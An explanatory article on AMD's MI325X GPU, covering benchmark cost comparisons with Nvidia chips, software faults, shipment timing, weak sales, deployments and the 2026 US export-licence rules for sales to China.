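- Reasoning and summarisation: $2.75 to $3.00, against $2.10 to $2.40 for the MI300X

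A neocloud could therefore have charged slightly more for an MI325X than for an H200 and still offered good value for reasoning and summarisation. Renters struggled to find MI325Xs because supply was short, and the tests do not show that the chip was too slow for its market price. Larger customers could get much better terms than those on one-month rentals. Chen and colleagues estimated that AMD itself rented about 4,000 MI300Xs from cloud companies for $1.50 an hour each.

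### Software faults in the 2025 tests

Engineers at AMD and Nvidia supplied their best settings and fixed faults reported to them. Few customers would have matched the results without this help. The serving frameworks had so many poorly documented settings that nobody could test all the combinations, and AMD had added more. A full run on one type of chip took 60 to 120 hours, while the frameworks changed almost every week. AMD also asked several times for new runs with features it had just finished, so the tests did not all use the same software versions.

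AMD maintained a separate version of vLLM, which required another test set-up, but had dropped it by the time of publication. SGLang crashed on AMD's chips during the work. Its automated tests for AMD covered less than 10% of what its tests for Nvidia covered, so an update was more likely to break something unnoticed. Nvidia's software also had faults besides the trouble with DeepSeek. The new TensorRT-LLM server had no ready-made package, and installing it from source took hours.

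Accuracy was a more serious problem. A quarter of the models that Chen and colleagues checked failed accuracy tests on AMD's chips, and most scored worse than on Nvidia's. Cost per token does not reflect this, because wrong answers count the same as right ones.

The analysts blamed AMD's slow progress partly on a shortage of chips for its own developers. They estimated that AMD spent about $13 million renting clusters for internal research in the first quarter of 2025, compared with about $750 million buying back its shares.

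### InferenceX in 2026

SemiAnalysis has since turned this kind of test into InferenceX, a continuously updated public benchmark. It compares the chips at the same interactivity, which is the number of tokens per second that each user receives. InferenceX tests the MI325X on vLLM and SGLang, and the H200 on those two and TensorRT-LLM, but its comparison tables do not show which framework produced each result. The costs in the H200 comparisons below use the hourly rates of $1.10 and $1.22, which SemiAnalysis bases partly on price surveys from July 2026.

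SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H200 vs MI325X* is the clearest comparison with the H200. It uses FP8, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

| Tokens/s per user | MI325X, tokens/s per chip | H200, tokens/s per chip | MI325X, cost per million tokens | H200, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 1,769 | 3,521 | $0.17 | $0.096 |
| 58 | 1,354 | 2,516 | $0.23 | $0.13 |
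| 83 | 756 | 1,705 | $0.40 | $0.20 |

Each cost per million tokens is the GPU's hourly cost divided by its hourly throughput. An MI325X processes 1,769 tokens per second, or 6.37 million an hour, so at $1.10 an hour it costs $0.17 per million. The throughput must include prompt tokens, because if it counted only answers, the H200 would need more than twice its peak FP8 speed to process the prompts as well.

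The H200 is 40% to 51% cheaper in InferenceX, although the two chips were nearly equal in MLPerf on a model of the same size and in the same format. InferenceX uses much longer prompts, so prefill matters more. Software is probably another reason, since AMD's engineers tuned the MI325X by hand for MLPerf. At the lowest speed in the table, the model's arithmetic uses about 25% of the H200's peak compute but only 9% of the MI325X's, which suggests that the MI325X gains very little from its higher peak.

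Results are less consistent in tests with recorded sessions of coding agents, where the context grows with each step and the server can reuse most of it from its cache. On GLM 5.3, a model with 744 billion weights, the MI325X cost 1% to 11% more per token than the H200 in FP8 at speeds of 23 to 64 tokens per second, according to SemiAnalysis. On Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion weights, the MI325X cost about three times as much as the H200 at 60 tokens per second ($0.084 per million tokens against $0.026) but the same at 175.

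The Qwen result is less reliable than it looks, because InferenceX lists exactly the same MI325X throughput at 60, 117 and 175 tokens per second. InferenceX estimates values between measured points, and it apparently had very few for this chip. A configuration tuned for 60 tokens per second might have done much better. At 5 to 9 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis lists more than four times that throughput for the MI325X, at $0.02 per million tokens. The MI300X cost $0.08 at those speeds, and the difference in memory bandwidth is too small to explain the gap.

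The MI325X does worst in SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs MI325X*, a comparison with Nvidia's older chip. At three increasing speeds per user, the MI325X costs $1.34, $2.13 and $3.66 per million tokens, while the H100 costs between $1.24 and $1.31. The summary table doesn't list the model, number format, framework or exact speeds, and the costs imply an older MI325X rate of about $1.25 an hour. At $1.10 an hour, the MI325X would still cost about $3.25 per million tokens at the highest speed.

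The H100 was probably running in a much larger system. It served 650 to 780 requests at once, compared with 11 to 41 for the MI325X, while its throughput per chip was at most three times as high. At equal speed per user, these numbers imply 17 to 20 times as many H100s as MI325Xs. If the MI325X results come from one eight-chip server, the H100 results come from a cluster of well over 100 chips, which could use disaggregated serving. The comparison would then reflect the performance of Nvidia's software across many servers more than the difference between the two chips.

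SemiAnalysis also uses the same MI325X measurements in comparisons with other AMD chips. In *MI300X vs MI325X*, the MI325X is 30% cheaper per token at the lowest speed but 3% more expensive at the highest. In *MI325X vs MI355X*, the MI355X produces 9 times as many tokens per chip at the lowest speed and 19 times as many at the highest. In AMD's tuned MLPerf entries, it produces only 2.7 times as many, even with FP4, so much of the difference in InferenceX probably comes from software and the size of the system.

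## Sales, deployments and export licences

By the time customers could buy the MI325X in quantity, Nvidia was already shipping the B200. SemiAnalysis blames this timing for the chip's poor sales. AMD does not report sales of the MI325X separately, so evidence of its sales comes from analysts' estimates, remarks on earnings calls and a few known installations.

### When the chip shipped

MI325X shipments began in the second quarter of 2025, about three quarters after the H200's, according to the SemiAnalysis article *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, April 2025). A month later, Chen and colleagues also dated volume shipments to the second quarter, one quarter after the first B200 servers. They wrote that the MI325X should have shipped alongside the H200 in the third quarter of 2024.

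AMD gave earlier dates. In February 2025 its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that volume production had begun in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to CRN's *AMD CEO*. On the next earnings call, in May, she said that MI325X shipments had increased during the first quarter to supply new cloud and enterprise customers.

The production date fits SemiAnalysis' account, because server makers have to build the chips into systems, test them and deliver them. At launch, AMD had expected systems to become widely available a quarter after its first production shipments. The May statement is harder to reconcile with that account. AMD may have counted chips when they shipped to server makers, while SemiAnalysis counted from when customers received large numbers of them. AMD had at least one system before the second quarter, since it tested one for the MLPerf results published in early April.

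The length of the delay also depends on which planned date it is measured from. AMD had announced the chip for the fourth quarter of 2024, not the third, so by SemiAnalysis' dates it was one or two quarters behind its public schedule.

Even a short delay hurt the MI325X because its successor, the MI350 series, came so soon. AMD (2025) told investors in August that volume production of the MI350 series had begun in June, ahead of schedule. If SemiAnalysis is right, customers had been receiving the MI325X in large numbers for only about one quarter by then.

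### Why buyers passed it over

Most potential buyers of the MI325X chose the B200 instead, according to Chen and colleagues. Patel and colleagues considered this the obvious choice because the B200 cost much less for its performance. They reported that AMD had sold only "minimal volumes" of the MI325X. In MLPerf, the B200 was about three times as fast as the MI325X.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. Patel and colleagues wrote that they had been reporting a lack of interest in the chip for a year, so it began well before the delay. Software probably put some buyers off. Su acknowledged many gaps in ROCm when SemiAnalysis presented its complaints in December 2024.

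Patel and colleagues also questioned how long AMD would support each generation of chips, and asked why customers should commit to one for years if AMD did not. AMD rented most of its own programmers' chips on contracts of less than a year, so in 2027 it might have few old ones left for maintaining software, while customers would still be using theirs.

Meta was the only very large cloud company to buy considerable volumes of the MI325X, according to Chen and colleagues. Microsoft had been an important early customer for AMD's accelerators, but according to SemiAnalysis' demand estimates, it was disappointed in early 2024 and placed no follow-on orders for the rest of that year. That disappointment must have been with the MI300X, because the MI325X was not yet on sale.

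By April 2025, Patel and colleagues saw new interest from OpenAI (through the cloud company Oracle) and a few other large customers, provided that AMD offered very low prices. Some of this demand went to the next-generation MI355X. In August, AMD said Oracle was building a cluster of more than 27,000 nodes with that chip.

Consistent with this account, Chen and colleagues estimate that AMD's share of data-centre AI GPUs rose steadily from early 2023 but fell in the first quarter of 2025 as Nvidia increased Blackwell production. They expected another fall in the second quarter, when the MI325X was becoming available in volume.

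### What AMD has reported

AMD publishes revenue for its data-centre segment, which combines Instinct accelerators with EPYC server processors. It also reported more than $5 billion in Instinct revenue for 2024. The MI325X can account for only a small part of that, because volume production began only in the fourth quarter.

The MI325X should have had its best chance to affect AMD's results in the second quarter of 2025. Data-centre revenue was $3.2 billion, 14% more than a year earlier but 12% less than in the previous quarter. The AI business shrank from a year earlier. Su attributed the decline to US export restrictions, which had almost entirely stopped sales of the MI308 to China, and to AMD's move to the MI350 series.

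The MI308 is a slower version of the MI300X that AMD made for China to comply with earlier export rules. The restrictions on it also led to a charge of about $800 million in that quarter for inventory and related costs, but this was not a write-down of unsold MI325Xs.

Su described "solid progress with MI300 and MI325", with new orders and wider use among large customers and AI cloud companies. She said seven of the ten leading model builders and AI companies used Instinct chips. But she did not distinguish the MI325X from the MI300X, which had been on sale for a year and a half, so her remarks are compatible with SemiAnalysis' claim that few customers bought the newer chip. The revenue figures don't show how well the MI325X sold either, since growing processor sales could hide weak accelerator sales in the same segment.

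AMD's data-centre revenue reached a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 97% more than a year earlier, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). This growth is weak evidence about the MI325X, because by then AMD was promoting the MI455X, which is two generations newer.

### Known deployments

The largest known installation belongs to TensorWave, a neocloud that uses only AMD accelerators. In May 2025 it raised $100 million to expand and said it was deploying 8,192 MI325Xs for training. In July it showed the installed, liquid-cooled machines. The cluster has 1,024 servers and would draw about 14 megawatts at SemiAnalysis' estimate of 1.69 kW per accelerator. AMD's venture arm was one of the round's two lead investors, so the purchase is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unconnected company.

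| Operator | Number of MI325Xs | Date | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorWave | 8,192 | July 2025 | Training, for rental customers | Installed |
| Meta | "Considerable", according to Chen and colleagues | By May 2025 | Not stated | In use or on order |
| MangoBoost | 16 | September 2025 | MLPerf inference test | Ran with four MI300X servers |
| AMD | 64 | June 2026 | MLPerf training test | Ran across eight servers |

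The cloud companies Vultr and DigitalOcean also rent out MI325Xs. A provider can offer the chip with only a few servers, so their listings don't show how many each company has.

### The January 2026 export rule

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that decides on applications, used to review those for chips as fast as the MI325X under a presumption of denial. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the same approach would apply to AMD. A BIS rule of 15 January 2026 put this into practice. It allows case-by-case review for chips that stay below two limits:

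- a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000
- a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s

TPP is a chip's peak dense speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the MI325X in FP8, this gives

2,615 × 8 = 20,920.

The result is almost the same in BF16, because the speed halves when the bit length doubles. The table gives the same calculation for the other chips.

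| | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| MI300X | 20,920 | 5,300 GB/s | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 7,700 GB/s | No |

The MI325X is only 0.4% below the TPP limit. A maximum clock speed of 2.11 GHz instead of 2.10 GHz would have put it over. This narrow margin suggests that officials chose the limit to fit this chip.

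The MI325X has a much higher TPP than the H200 because TPP measures peak speed, although the H200 was slightly faster in most MLPerf tests. A TPP limit high enough to include the MI325X is therefore a third higher than one that would just include the H200. Nvidia could in principle offer China a chip considerably faster than the H200 that still qualified for case-by-case review.

To get a licence for a chip that qualifies for review, the exporter must also show that the chip is commercially available in the United States, that sales to China will not delay American orders and that making the chips will not reduce manufacturing capacity for US customers. An independent US laboratory must check the chips' performance before they go to China. The Chinese buyer must have security procedures and screen its own customers, to prevent prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. The Commerce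 Department called these conditions "significant additional national security-related requirements", according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

The testing requirement also exposes the chips to a tariff. On 14 January, Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for those that stay in the country for purposes such as US data centres. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, and the importer pays the duty if they pass through the United States on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the import duty still gives the government a share of the sale.

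The tariff covers two narrow ranges of performance, one of which fits the H200. The other is a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s, which fits the MI325X but not the MI300X. The White House named the MI308 as its AMD example, but that chip falls outside both ranges because AMD designed it for an older and much lower TPP limit.

### Why weak US sales limit exports

The rule also caps AMD's MI325X shipments to China at 50% of its MI325X shipments to US customers.

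The cap favours chips that sold well in the United States. To ship 100,000 MI325Xs to China, AMD would need to have shipped 200,000 to American customers, more than 24 times the size of TensorWave's cluster. That cluster would support exports of 4,096 chips. Sales of the MI355X do not count towards the MI325X's limit, because the cap applies to each product separately. Few American customers are likely to place large new orders for a chip that AMD has replaced. The H200 had much stronger US sales, so the same percentage gives Nvidia a far larger allowance.

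In February 2026, Su told investors that AMD had applied for licences to sell the MI325 in China under the new policy. AMD's accelerator sales in China at the time were of the MI308, which brought in about $390 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 under separate licences.

### The licence records released in November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential BIS licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

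J News Network, citing a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026, reported that 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips requested were approved, or about a quarter. The approvals covered 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026. They were for the H200 and the MI325X, so the total excludes MI308 sales.

AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists the approvals for four Chinese companies:

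- Tencent: 150,000
- Alibaba: 75,000
- Baidu: 43,000
- BYD: 4,000

Together the four companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military.

Neither the committee's announcement nor the company totals separate the H200 from the MI325X. Most of the approved chips were probably H200s. If even a quarter had been MI325Xs, the 50% cap would have required AMD to ship about 440,000 of them to US customers, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' "minimal volumes". Nvidia also made the largest request that J News Network describes, which was for 445,000 H200s for Tencent alone.

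As of the May summary, BIS had marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) also notes. In July, the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that deliveries had begun but that there had been "very few".

Chinese buyers also needed permission from their own government. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s in August, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Those 20,000 chips equal about 2% of the US approvals. Each company had a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). James thought the deliveries had come too late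 for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over much of the market. AMD would face the same competition with a chip that few Chinese programmers have used.

When the committee published the records in November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite having received some licences. AMD said it complied with US export law but did not say whether it had received licences for the MI325X or delivered any of the chips.
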